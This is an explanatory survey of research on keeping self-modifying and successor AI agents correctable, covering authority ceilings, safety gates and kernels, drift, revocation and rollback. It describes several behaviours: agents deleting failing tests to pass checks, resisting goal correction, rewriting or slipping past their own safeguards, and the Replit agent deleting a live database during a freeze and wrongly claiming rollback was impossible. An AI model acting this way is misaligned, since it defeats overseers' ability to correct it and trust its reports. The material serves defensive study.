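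Pₜ = Pₜ(proposed) ∩ B.

An agent's authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow towards the ceiling only if specified evidence supports the increase. Suppose the software team lets its coding agent edit files and run tests, and sets a ceiling that also includes publishing its edits. The agent may publish once its tests pass. The envelope allows new notes and local tools but not a different model provider. If someone switches the provider, the monitor suspends the whole grant, even though the agent has not requested any new permissions.

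The agent could meet the condition for publishing by deleting a failing test. The paper therefore treats evidence that an agent can produce itself as a way to reduce mistakes, and relies on the ceiling for security. To stop a misbehaving agent from publishing, the team would have to require evidence that the agent can't produce, such as a colleague's signature. The agent's authority also tends to grow over time, since evidence remains valid once the agent has obtained it. The paper suggests withdrawing permissions that the agent hasn't used for some time, though the agent could regain them in the same way it first got them.

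A permission grant that covers only testing would no longer apply when the coding agent moves to publishing. This can catch a risk that comparing files would miss, because the possible consequences change even if every file stays the same.

The paper includes no experiments and leaves revocation across generations and the authority of whole populations unsolved. For example, two successors could each stay within the envelope and a ceiling of 100 units but together spend 200. The two proposals could be combined by using a check that a new version stayed within its envelope as evidence in the second step of Zhu and Wang's protocol.

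*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers another way to avoid unnecessary approvals. It separates changes that require a re-evaluation from those where the re-evaluation also alters what the agent may do. The size of a change doesn't determine which kind it is. Replacing the coding agent's model might require new tests but leave its permissions unchanged, while a one-line change to its settings might give it access to the live server. If a program can do the re-evaluation, people might need to decide only the cases where the agent's permissions would change.

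All these policies depend on a check the agent can't alter. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* treats changes to the sandbox, the approval policy or the logs as a separate class, because they can weaken the protection that made the original grant safe. After such a change, protected actions should stop until someone with authority outside the agent's grant has made or approved the update.

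## Self-modification and the agent's power over its own safeguards

Agents increasingly store notes, add skills and rewrite their instructions, which changes how they work later. If a coding agent is allowed to edit the files that contain an approval check, a change meant to speed up the work can remove the check. A team that watches only for subagents and replacements will miss this, because no new agent is created.

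### What an agent can change

Self-modification can change four parts of a system, including the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to text.

| What changes | Example | How visible the change is | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and skills | The agent saves "the team likes quick clean-ups" | People can read the note but can't easily tell how much it will affect later decisions | Deleting a note is easy, but later notes may already build on it |
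| Prompts and harness code | The agent rewrites its standing instructions | Comparing versions shows every edited line | Restoring the file leaves behind any notes written under the new version |
| Weights | The agent trains on its own past work | People see the change only through behaviour | Complete if someone kept a copy, but everything learned since is lost |
| The rule that decides which changes stay | The agent lowers the score a new skill must reach | As visible as other code, if a log exists | Restoring the rule doesn't remove the changes it let through |

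Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, uses a similar division and argues that the most consequential changes are the hardest to see. A simple formula expresses how hard each layer is to govern:

g = μ · c · (1 − r) / (o + 0.05).

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects the rest of the system, r is how reversible it is and o is how observable it is. Tallam's example inputs give scores of 0.02 for the agent's written description of itself, 0.61 for its memory and 0.90 for its weights. The inputs are illustrative rather than measured, and the ranking depends on them. Tallam sets the reversibility of weights at 0.1, but 0.9 might be fairer for a team that keeps old copies. The score for weights would then be 0.10, well below the score for memory.

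Tallam also tested whether restoring a visible layer restores behaviour. An agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent store memories while users asked for speed, and then put the original description back. Another model rated how decisive the agent's answers were on five tasks, such as whether to release a barely tested fix. On a scale from 1 to 7, the agent scored 2.0 with the original description and no memories, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift remained:

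(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

The experiment lacks an important control, an agent that kept the careful description throughout and received the same requests. One request asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so the control agent might have become just as decisive. Still, the result shows that restoring an agent's prompt may not restore its behaviour if its memories remain.

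Self-modification may also erase the records that people need for a rollback or an audit. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a legal argument about the duties of company directors, warns that each cycle of self-modification can overwrite the evidence linking an output to a decision and a responsible person. It recommends unalterable logs, sandboxes and human approval of sensitive changes.

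### Keeping a goal and keeping it correctable

An agent that can rewrite its own goal may have good reason to keep it unchanged. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In the paper's model, each action the agent takes also selects its next goal or its next policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions.

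Suppose the coding agent expects to score 60 out of 100 points on its job. It could rewrite its goal so that every outcome scores 100, but it would then do no useful work.

| Type of agent | Goal it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Present or changed | 60 | 100 |
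| Ignorant | Its present goal | Present, even after a change | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Changed | 60 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it doesn't realise that the change would affect its behaviour, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. It values an action by

Q = E[uₜ + γ · Vₜ(πₜ₊₁)],

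where uₜ is the utility under its present goal, γ is the discount factor, and Vₜ(πₜ₊₁) is the value, again under its present goal, of following the new policy from then on. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy for its goal, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions for that goal. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

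But an agent that protects its goal may also resist people's attempts to correct it. Suppose the team discovers that the goal rewards deleting failing tests and wants to replace it. Under the new goal, the agent would earn only 40 points by the old measure. A realistic agent compares 40 with 60 and has a reason to prevent the correction, just as it had a reason not to rewrite the goal itself. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the agent will resist if its designers specified the goal wrongly. This resistance follows from the same reasoning as their theorem but is not part of it, because their model covers only changes the agent makes to itself. Designers could make the goal reward staying correctable, but then the theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes a goal that neither rewards nor punishes self-modification.

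The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider one that may choose any action whose value is within ε of the best. Such an agent discounts the future, so harm that arrives much later looks small now, and a self-modification with disastrous late effects can fall within the tolerance. By step t, the loss can reach

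min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the agent can achieve at most 10. The possible loss is 0.001 at first, about 0.1 at step 45, and the full 10 by step 89. By contrast, an agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal can lose at most 2ε / (1 − γ), or 0.02, however long it runs.

These are worst cases for an agent that can change anything about itself. People also cannot correct the agent in this model, and Tětek and colleagues see their result as a reason for more research on correction. Correction could interrupt the growth in losses if the agent still learns from it.

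### Losing the ability to learn from correction

An agent may accept every correction and still learn nothing from it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call an agent teachable if it can still take in new human information, such as feedback or revised rules, after any sequence of self-modifications that its controls permit. They argue that an agent can lose this ability while its task scores hold steady or improve. If feedback tends to lower its score, any change that weakens the effect of feedback will look like an improvement, even if the agent isn't hostile.

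The loss can occur along three axes:

- **Representation**, or what the agent can distinguish. If it stops distinguishing deleted files from archived ones because its score doesn't depend on the difference, it can't learn a rule about deletion.
- **Updating**, or how strongly new evidence changes the agent. The weight it gives to human feedback may shrink towards zero while the weight on task reward stays high.
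- **Meta-decision**, or which self-edits the agent accepts. It may come to reject any edit that would make it easier to correct.

Even an agent with fixed weights can become harder to teach. The coding agent could rewrite its harness to store each of the team's complaints as an exception that applies to only one folder. The team would find every complaint on record, but the agent would make the same mistake in the next folder.

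Wang and colleagues extend a rule from their earlier work, under which a self-edit has to pass two gates:

U(after) ≥ U(before) and T(after) ≥ τ.

U is the agent's usefulness, T is its teachability and τ is the minimum teachability required, which depends on the field of use. The proposed ways to estimate T are to give the edited agent a fixed set of corrections and measure how much it changes, or to test whether it can unlearn a behaviour from a limited number of examples. Suppose an edit raises the coding agent's task score from 80 to 84. The team gives a copy of the edited agent ten corrections about deleting files and counts how many it applies in new folders. The old version applied eight, but the edited one applies only three. If the minimum is six, the team rejects the edit despite the higher task score.

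The supporting experiments are small, and none involves an agent that edits itself. Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a simple classifier on artificial data, stopping one at a fixed amount of training and giving the other more than twice as much. The two versions had almost the same accuracy, at 91.7 and 91.5 per cent, but the gap between test loss and training loss rose from 0.030 to 0.058 with the longer training. After the same correction, the shorter-trained version improved by 0.0050 on held-out examples and the longer-trained one by 0.0044. In both comparisons, the reported spread is larger than the difference. The study covers only the updating axis, and Wang and colleagues call it a toy illustration.

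They concede that keeping an agent teachable may reduce its performance. A teachable agent also learns from anyone who controls its feedback, including an attacker who sends false corrections, so the gates need a separate rule about whose corrections count. Losing teachability interferes less with stopping an agent than with redirecting it.

### Testing a change before keeping it

Everitt and colleagues use Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as an example of self-modification. It rewrites its code only after proving that the change will help. Language-model agents can't supply such proofs, even setting aside the Löbian obstacle, so practical systems test their changes instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps a collection of self-modified coding agents and tests them on benchmarks.

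Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, test changes while the agent is in use. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent changes its behaviour by writing rules for itself. Each rule goes through four stages:

1. **Detect.** A program scores the agent's work after every turn and looks for a stall or a drop.
2. **Notice.** The program records the problem in a workspace outside the conversation.
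3. **Heal.** The agent reads the record and writes a rule to prevent the problem.
4. **Validate.** A gate that the agent can't edit tests the rule and decides whether to keep it.

The gate tests the new rule by applying it in replays of up to three recorded failures and up to two protected sessions, in which the agent had done well on some measures. It keeps the rule only if the rule's target measure rises by at least 0.05 in at least one failure and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any session. This resembles the two-gate rule, except that its second condition protects existing performance rather than teachability.

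When a task can't be replayed, the gate checks the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure becomes rarer. This check can't detect damage elsewhere. In the four runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks without replay, the gate rejected nothing.

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on command-line, customer-service and everyday application tasks, with and without the harness, for 16 paired comparisons. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate rejected 1,062 of them. It based 383 of the rejections on replay, and in 211 of those (55 per cent) the rule had fixed the failure that prompted it but damaged something that previously worked. The gate also kept 420 rules on the basis of replay, so about a third of the rules that fixed their target (211 of 631) did detectable damage elsewhere. A gate that checked only the target would have kept those 211 rules. The true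 share could be higher, because each test included at most two protected sessions.

Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically distinguishable from zero. In one of these, which covered 166 tasks, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. It is unclear whether the gate caused the gains, because the study didn't include agents that kept every rule they wrote. The harness also raised costs by 72 per cent and made runs roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

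Rules that pass tests separately can still do harm together. In one run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness's advantage fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the average number of active rules rose from 13 to 70. Across the five runs with such data, the advantage grew in three and shrank in two. Another guard retests the whole set of rules, but only on recorded failures and only for drops of at least 0.05, so it couldn't detect a small decline spread over many tasks. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) lists validating combined behaviour as an open problem for self-modifying systems.

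The gate also protects only what it measures. Suppose the coding agent proposes the rule "remove duplicates without waiting for a reply". If the rule gets more tasks finished and no measure records whether the agent asked first, the gate keeps it. Tayebati and colleagues note that the gate could include signals about safety or permission, but theirs measured task performance. They also assume the agent isn't trying to get around the gate.

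### Keeping the check outside the agent

Both the two-gate rule and the Self-Healing Harness need a gate that the agent can't edit. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal reason. If a program can rewrite all of its own source, it can change any safety rule written there. An evaluator could veto such changes, but if its code is also in the source, the program can rewrite the evaluator first and then the rule. Unconditional protection therefore requires something outside the program that the program can't write to. The result shows that some sequence of changes removes the rule, but not that an agent is likely to find that sequence.

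In *Exo* (2026), the agent can edit the harness policies that govern its prompts, tools, memory and compaction. A protected layer of the harness holds the durable history and privileged resources, and a guardian program controls when an edited version becomes active. Rules can still be lost in the editable part. For example, an agent that rewrites its compaction code could drop "ask before deleting" from every summary without touching the protected layer.

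The check itself may also be faulty. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent that cannot reach the grading code, hidden test data or credentials. The system rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file. It also holds suspiciously large gains for review, which could catch an agent that has found a flaw in the grading. Even so, two verifiers had flaws for a full iteration before the operator fixed them, and agents could have exploited these flaws without altering either verifier.

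A safety kernel applies the same separation to actions as well as edits. Like the governance program in Constraint State Governance, it has to authorise anything consequential the agent does. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, set four requirements:

1. The kernel runs as its own process, and the agent can't write to it.
2. Every consequential action passes through the kernel before taking effect, and the agent has no other path.
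3. If the kernel fails or the agent can't reach it, the action doesn't happen.
4. Every allowed action leaves signed evidence that outsiders can verify.

Such a kernel would supply corrigibility through the way people deploy the agent, whether or not the agent's goals favour it.

Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, which makes the kernel, and they tested it on a self-modifying system with a purpose-built adversary. The adversary attempted 1,000 self-modifications, 704 of them aimed at the safety-critical core, and the kernel blocked all 704. It also blocked all 300 modifications attempted while the operator's kill switch was on. If the kernel blocks every edit to the core, 704 blocked attempts are not much more informative than one. The test provides little evidence about routes that the adversary didn't try.

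The main objection is that a kernel guards only the actions routed through it. Each deployment therefore has to meet the second requirement, complete mediation, in practice, as it does with Constraint State Governance. Dobrin and Chmiel include a check that fails the build if one of their control points is missing, and a monitor that looks for allowed actions that bypassed a control point. These help with known control points, but not with a path nobody thought of, which has no control point to check.

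Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel checks a model's actions but doesn't filter what it writes, so the coding agent could tell a colleague that the old tests are safe to delete, and the colleague might delete them. If the kernel permits ordinary notes, the agent could also write that the team has approved all future clean-ups. The kernel would then allow an unapproved deletion if it relied on the note, but not if it checked the approval itself. The kernel also can't stop a person with the operator's key from signing a harmful policy.

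New abilities can widen these gaps. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* recommends that an agent should never gain authority by creating a capability. If the coding agent writes itself a tool for publishing software, it should still need permission to publish.

### Drift that repeated correction misses

A gate that reviews changes one at a time can still let an agent change a great deal through small steps that each look acceptable. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a hypothetical coding model, CodeBot, that passes its safety evaluation and then keeps learning from its users. Some users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and over six months CodeBot becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities. Nobody intended this, and the evaluation no longer describes the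 model in use. The same problem arises for any evaluation of a system that keeps changing.

Repeatedly correcting an agent's changes to itself can reduce harmful drift, but it may leave the drift that reviewers can't detect. Suppose that of every 100 changes that raise an agent's score, 80 are harmless, 18 do harm that reviewers notice and 2 do harm that they miss. Reviewers reject the 18, and the agent tries again until a change passes. The share of harmful changes among those accepted falls from 20 per cent to 2 in 82, or 2.4 per cent. After 50 accepted changes, though, the chance that at least one is harmful is 71 per cent, and any such harm is of a kind that reviewers miss. A long run of clean reviews is therefore weak evidence that the agent hasn't changed for the worse.

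So far, correction has only filtered the agent's changes. If the agent learns from rejections which edits reviewers notice, correction also becomes a selection pressure that favours hidden harm. The mix might shift to 80 harmless changes, 5 with visible harm and 15 with hidden harm. About 16 per cent of accepted changes would then be harmful, even though reviewers would be rejecting fewer. Tallam similarly argues that if people watch an agent's description of itself more closely than its memory, optimisation will tend to change the memory instead, and a stable description will no longer indicate stable behaviour. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

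This problem gets worse the more the agent learns about the reviewers. A team could discard rejected changes without telling the agent why, or train it only on work that passed. Either would weaken the selection pressure but make the agent harder to teach, since it can't learn from corrections it never receives. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent feedback on its work but withhold the results of monitoring for hidden harm. The agent may still infer something about that monitoring by seeing which changes survive.

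Teams can also detect more of the drift. If an agent learns only through written notes and rules, reviewers can read everything it has kept, although they may misjudge its effect. If the agent's weights change, reviewers can judge the change only by its behaviour. Tests the agent has never seen can reveal some drift that tests it has seen miss.

A gate that compares each version only with the one before can miss a gradual decline. If it allows a fall of up to 0.04 each time, ten updates could lower a score by 0.4. Comparing every version with the one the team originally evaluated would expose the decline. Tallam recommends this kind of monitoring, with alerts for cumulative change, but it can't detect a change in something that nobody measures.

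A stricter option is to return the agent to the evaluated version at regular intervals. This limits how far undetected drift can go, but the agent loses anything useful it has learned. If the team restores the model and the harness but keeps the agent's notes to save that knowledge, the notes can bring the drift back.

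## What remains after a stop, and who controls it

An agent can leave behind more than notes. When the software team shuts its coding agent down for good, the agent's login may still work, a deletion may still be queued, and a customer may be reading an email the agent sent that morning. Residual custody means control over these leftovers, though it is not an established term. For each item, the team needs to know who holds it, who can release or destroy it, and how long it will last.

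| What remains | Who usually holds it | Who can release or destroy it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid credentials | Any process with a copy | The service that issued them | Until they expire or the issuer revokes them |
| Queued or half-finished actions | The queue's operator or an outside service | The same operator, until the action takes effect | Until the action runs, fails or expires |
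| Scheduled jobs | The operating system or a cloud provider | Whoever administers the schedule | Indefinitely, if the job repeats |
| Stored memories | The team or the vendor of the memory service | Anyone who can edit the store, perhaps including other agents | Until someone deletes them and every summary based on them |
| Copies of the agent | Whoever runs the machine or keeps the backup | The same person or company | As long as any copy exists |
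| Effects in the world | The people and organisations affected | Often nobody on the team | Sometimes permanently |

It is usually safer to block every pending action, save a copy of the records, and have a named person decide what to do with each item than to delete everything at once. The notes and the queue may be the only evidence of what went wrong, and a queued refund may be money the team owes a customer.

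### Why a list of current permissions isn't enough

To decide whether a queued action may go ahead, the team may need to know where its permission came from. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduled data export. An organisation lets Agent 1 export data, Agent 1 passes the permission to Agent 2, and Agent 2 schedules an export. The organisation then revokes Agent 1's permission. The export must not run unless Agent 2 has another permission, such as one the organisation gave it directly.

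Before the revocation, the list of who may export data is the same in both cases, so a system that stores only this list can't make the right decision afterwards. It also needs a record of who granted what to whom, or at least enough of that record to work out the effect of any later revocation.

The number of cases that such a list can't tell apart grows quickly. Suppose authority passes down a chain from the organisation through N agents. Any extra grant that skips a link changes nothing now, because the agent at its end already has permission through the chain. But if someone later cuts the chain, that grant may be all that keeps the agent authorised. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants, and each may be present or absent, so the same list of permissions can conceal

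2^(N(N−1)/2)

different situations. For ten agents that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. Recording which one applies takes only 45 bits, so storage is not the problem. The system has to keep the record accurate as permissions change.

Language models did this poorly in Choi and colleagues' tests. The researchers built pairs of cases with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. GPT-5.6 succeeded on 30 of 32 pairs when it saw the full history of grants, but on none when it saw a 256-token extract, because the extract was identical for both cases in every pair. In another test, two smaller models kept their own notes as events arrived. Qwen succeeded on 57 of 96 pairs with its notes and on 94 with an exact record. The exact record would have fitted within the limit on the notes, so lack of space doesn't explain the difference.

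A program outside the model can prevent harm without improving the model's judgement. In separate runs, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions when a check could only advise and eight when it could refuse them. All eight took effect in the advisory runs, and none did in the others. The program still needs a record of which permissions were granted, so someone has to keep that record after the agents are gone.

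### When old authority can no longer cause an effect

Even a correct revocation may come too late for work that has already passed a permission check. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this in widely used software by pausing work after it was authorised, changing the permission or the data, and then letting the work continue.

| System | What appeared settled | What happened anyway | Repair |
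|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, which hosts code | An application had approved one version of a change | GitHub merged a later version in 25 of 25 trials | Name the approved version in the merge request |
| Kubernetes, which manages programs on servers | The permission was gone and new requests failed | An earlier request took effect in 30 of 30 trials | Check the permission again just before saving |
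| NATS, which passes messages between programs | The queue was empty, with nothing pending | A message already delivered caused a new publication in 30 of 30 trials | Wait for the receiving program to finish |
| Kafka, which stores streams of messages | Kafka had reported the permission deleted | A server that hadn't yet applied the deletion accepted a message in 10 of 10 trials | Block new use and wait for earlier requests |

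With the repairs, none of the forbidden effects occurred and all the legitimate work finished. The trials show that these routes exist but not how often work takes them, because Santos-Grueiro chose the systems and deliberately created the delays.

Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three conditions that a report of "revoked" might mean:

- **Future-use closure:** nobody can obtain a new authorisation under the old permission.
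- **Effect closure:** no work that already has an authorisation can still cause an effect the application forbids.
- **Quiescence:** no work under the old authorisation can still cause any effect, permitted or not.

Authority has ended only when it cannot be used to start new actions (future-use closure) and actions already started cannot have effects beyond what was approved (effect closure). Requiring all activity to stop (quiescence) is stricter than necessary. For example, a merge request that names the approved version can safely keep running, because GitHub will either merge that version or reject the request.

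The Kafka case shows how easily someone can declare too soon that authority has ended. Santos-Grueiro's first model treated revocation as complete once every server had applied it, but a request that had already passed its permission check could still write its message. The model did not extend to what Santos-Grueiro calls the effect frontier, the last point at which anything can prevent the effect. The repair, Effect Fence, makes each request hold a marker from its permission check until Kafka has written the message. Revocation blocks new markers and reports success only when no old ones remain.

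An agent's tools may also leave out a control that the underlying service offers. GitHub's interface lets a caller name the approved version, but the agent tool that Santos-Grueiro tested did not. In a sample of 20 operations, the agent tools kept the relevant control intact in 11, omitted it in two, weakened it in two and moved it to a different point in five. If the coding agent's only merge tool doesn't let it name the approved version, rereading the version before each merge shortens the gap between the check and the merge but can't close it.

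A team can check whether its own agent keeps permissions after they should have ended. *Lingering Authority* (2026), an earlier paper by Santos-Grueiro, tests this with a scripted coding agent that receives temporary permission to write, uses it once, and tries to write again after the permission should have ended.

### Closing every route across several services

A stopped agent may have left work with several companies at once. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, from the two researchers who designed the lineage cut, proposes a procedure called root-scoped quiescence. Its aim is to establish that one revoked source of authority has no remaining route to a protected effect. Programs may keep running if they rely on authority from elsewhere, so "quiescence" means less here than it does for Santos-Grueiro. The procedure has four steps:

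1. A central ledger retires the authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it, and lists every service and every message in transit that depends on it.
2. Each service installs a fence, which refuses any later action under the retired authority.
3. Each service accounts for the work it holds. The work has ended, took effect before the fence, or now relies on a separate permission that is still valid.
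4. A verifier combines the reports and matches every message sent with a record of what became of it.

Sent and received messages need to be matched because separate reports can all be true and still miss a message in transit. One service may report an empty outbox after sending a deployment request, and another may report an empty inbox just before the request arrives.

The third step protects legitimate work. Suppose a subagent serves both the software team and the company's finance department. If the team's authority ends, the subagent can continue a task only if the finance department's permission alone covers it. The ledger must record the switch to that permission, so that the subagent can't keep using the team's permission unnoticed. This requires the history of grants that Choi and colleagues describe.

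The verifier returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate. It returns "indeterminate" if evidence is missing, and never changes that to "quiescent" because of a time-out. If a team's agent used an outside service with no fence and no way to query pending work, the verdict may stay indeterminate permanently, which means the team can't rule out a late effect.

In the paper's tests, a worker program scheduled an action before anyone intervened. The action still took effect after the worker acknowledged a cancellation, and also after the ledger retired the authority without a fence. The service refused the same action when it had installed a fence. The tests cover 17 cases on a local system with no real outside services. They support the claim that a fence is needed where the effect happens, but they don't show that companies would agree to provide one.

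### Restoring software and repairing the world

A restriction on an agent can't reverse what the agent did before the restriction was in place. Suppose that on Monday the coding agent deletes a settings file, pays a contractor 500 dollars the team didn't owe, and emails a customer an unreleased price list. On Tuesday the team restores Sunday's version of the agent. The agent now behaves as it did on Sunday, but the file is still missing, the contractor still has the money, and the customer still has the prices.

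The team has less control over the remedy in each successive example. It can restore the file from Sunday's backup on its own, though it loses any edits made since. It can correct the payment only through a second payment in the other direction, which requires the contractor to agree or a bank to intervene. Both payments stay on record, and the team may lose fees and the use of the money in the meantime. Nothing can make the customer forget the price list. The team can send an email asking the customer to ignore it, which may limit the damage but doesn't put things back as they were on Sunday.

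Even restoring files can go wrong. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of undoing an agent's failed step. The ordinary restore command in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences, mainly because it ignores files Git isn't tracking. The task could not resume correctly in any of 15 trials. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 trials but failed when the agent had changed who could access a file. The Cordon system, which had recorded the agent's changes as they happened, succeeded in all 15.

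An agent may also be wrong about what its operator can restore. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. By his account on X, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but when he tried one, it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. A false assurance that a backup existed could have been worse, because he might then have taken further risks. An operator should therefore ask whoever controls the backups what can be restored, and test a restoration before needing one.

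Rewinding an agent can cause new damage if its memory no longer matches the world. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that sends Bob $500 and then crashes. The harness restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no memory of paying and pays again.

Banks often guard against this by giving each request a reference number and ignoring repeats. That works for ordinary programs, which resend the same request, but a language model may write a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. In the paper's simulated bank, all ten runs restored from a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, compared with none of the ten runs without a restore. Bob could exploit this by running a service that makes the agent crash after each payment. None of the 12 agent frameworks that Zheng and colleagues surveyed guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly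 once.

Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, keeps a log of irreversible actions outside the agent's restored memory. After a restoration, a language model compares each new action with the log:

- If the action means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the old result without repeating the action.
- If the action differs in substance, such as a payment to someone else, ACRFence blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work.
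- If the agent is about to reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns it beforehand.

Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model that does the comparing could make mistakes. For example, it might mistake a second payment that the team owes Bob for a repeat. *Resume Means Resume* describes another system, Crab, that also gives a restored agent saved responses so that it doesn't repeat finished actions.

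### Holding effects back

Cordon tries to avoid the need for repair by delaying effects until it can check the whole task. It handles a task in three stages:

1. The agent edits a private copy of the files and sees its own changes at once. Messages, payments and other outside actions go into a holding area called the effect outbox.
2. Cordon examines the file changes and waiting actions together, along with a record of which results each one drew on.
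3. If everything passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the actions. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the actions.

Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that no single step shows. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent reads error logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and drafts a message to co-workers. Each step is normal, but the message may disclose the key. Cordon stopped the forbidden effect in all 45 of their test tasks, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. The researchers designed the tasks around risks that span several steps, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

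Waiting for approval slows agents down. When someone approved every held action, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, an increase of 23 per cent. Excluding the waiting time, tasks were about a quarter faster than without Cordon. Chen and colleagues attribute this speedup to ending unsafe runs early, so it may not carry over to harmless tasks. Cordon didn't reduce the success rate on two benchmarks of harmless tasks, but the paper doesn't report how long those tasks took.

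The usual reply is that only irreversible effects need to wait. Cordon, for example, lets the agent edit files immediately because Cordon can discard the edits. Effect Fence also supports this reply to some extent. It reduced Kafka's throughput by 15 to 19 per cent on the protected route, but unrelated messages went through while it waited for an old request, whereas a cruder version that blocked the whole server held those messages up.

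The reply is sound, but it assumes that someone can tell which effects are irreversible. Deleting a file is reversible only if a backup exists, and a web search can reveal a secret to whoever runs the search engine. The agent also needs answers to some requests before it can finish a task, so a team would have to let these through after a quicker check. Cordon also depends on complete mediation, and once it has released an action, it can only record it and help compensate for it.

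Holding actions back also adds to what a stop leaves behind. If Cordon crashes while three of the coding agent's emails are waiting, they will still be there when it restarts. Someone has to be responsible for that outbox and cancel the emails if the team has shut the agent down. Cordon checks a task against the permissions in force at commit, so revoking permission before then should block the emails. But an email that has passed that check and is waiting to go out needs another check when it is sent, for the same reason that Kafka needed a fence.

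## Checking whether a descendant can still be corrected

Suppose the software team fine-tunes its coding agent, training it further on the team's own code, and wants to know whether it still stops when told to. The team can trace the changes made to the agent, test how it behaves, or read the reasoning and notes it produces. Each method needs a person who can judge the results.

### Tracing a behaviour from version to version

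A stop behaviour can split in two or disappear as a system changes. The preprint *A Structural Framework for Succession* (Shkrob, 2026) proposes a way to record this. Each version of the system is a state, and each change from one version to another is a modification. For every modification f, a relation R_f pairs properties of the earlier version with the properties that continue them in the later one. R_f(s) is the set of all continuations of the property s, and it may have no members, one or several.

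To follow s through a series of changes, start with the set L₀ = {s} and apply each relation to every member of the previous set. Lₙ then contains everything that continues s after n changes. The sizes of these sets give s one of three statuses:

- preserved, if every set has exactly one member
- diluted, if no set is empty but at least one has several members
- dead, if any set is empty

Suppose the team fine-tunes its agent, copies the result to servers A and B, and then distils both copies into a smaller model, which learns by imitating their output.

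| Step | Continuations of the stop behaviour | Status so far |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | s | Preserved |
| Fine-tuning | s′ | Preserved |
| Copying to two servers | s_A and s_B | Diluted |
| Distillation | None | Dead |

Copying counts as a split here because the record treats the two servers as one state. Death is permanent because nothing can continue an empty set, so if the team later trains the small model to halt, the record will show a new behaviour rather than a continuation of the old one. Dilution is also permanent. If distillation had kept only server A's stop behaviour, the last set would have one member again, but the status would still be "diluted".

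These statuses describe the record and don't establish whether a real model has the property. Both copies may halt perfectly even when the property is listed as "diluted". The stop command could also fail in an agent whose entry says "preserved", because someone has to decide that s′ continues s, either by testing the fine-tuned agent or by assuming it. If fine-tuning destroyed the behaviour, the table would still show it as preserved until somebody corrected the entry. Shkrob leaves the question of whether the behaviour survives to experiment.

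The statuses can also fail to show that two habits have merged. Suppose the original agent had separate habits of halting on command and asking before deleting, and the fine-tuned agent has one general habit of checking with the team. If the record lists the new habit as a continuation of both old ones, both count as preserved, even though the distinction between them is gone.

Two copies may also provide less protection than they seem to. Shkrob defines a cut number as the smallest number of recorded continuations that would have to be missing in reality for the whole line to vanish. After the copying step, the cut number is one, because both copies depend on the fine-tuned agent, s′. If s′ never had the stop behaviour, neither copy could have inherited it.

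### Choosing between identical copies

Suppose only one of the two copies may keep the authority to publish code. If swapping the copies throughout the record leaves every entry the same, a rule that uses only the record can't choose between them. Let σ be the swap and S(x) the rule's verdict on x. Because σ changes nothing except the labels, the verdict must stay the same:

S(s_A) = S(σ(s_A)) = S(s_B).

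Under the rule, therefore, either both copies count as heirs or neither does. Shkrob compares this to the two square roots of −1, i and −i. Swapping them leaves the algebra of real polynomials unchanged, so nothing in that algebra determines which is "the" square root.

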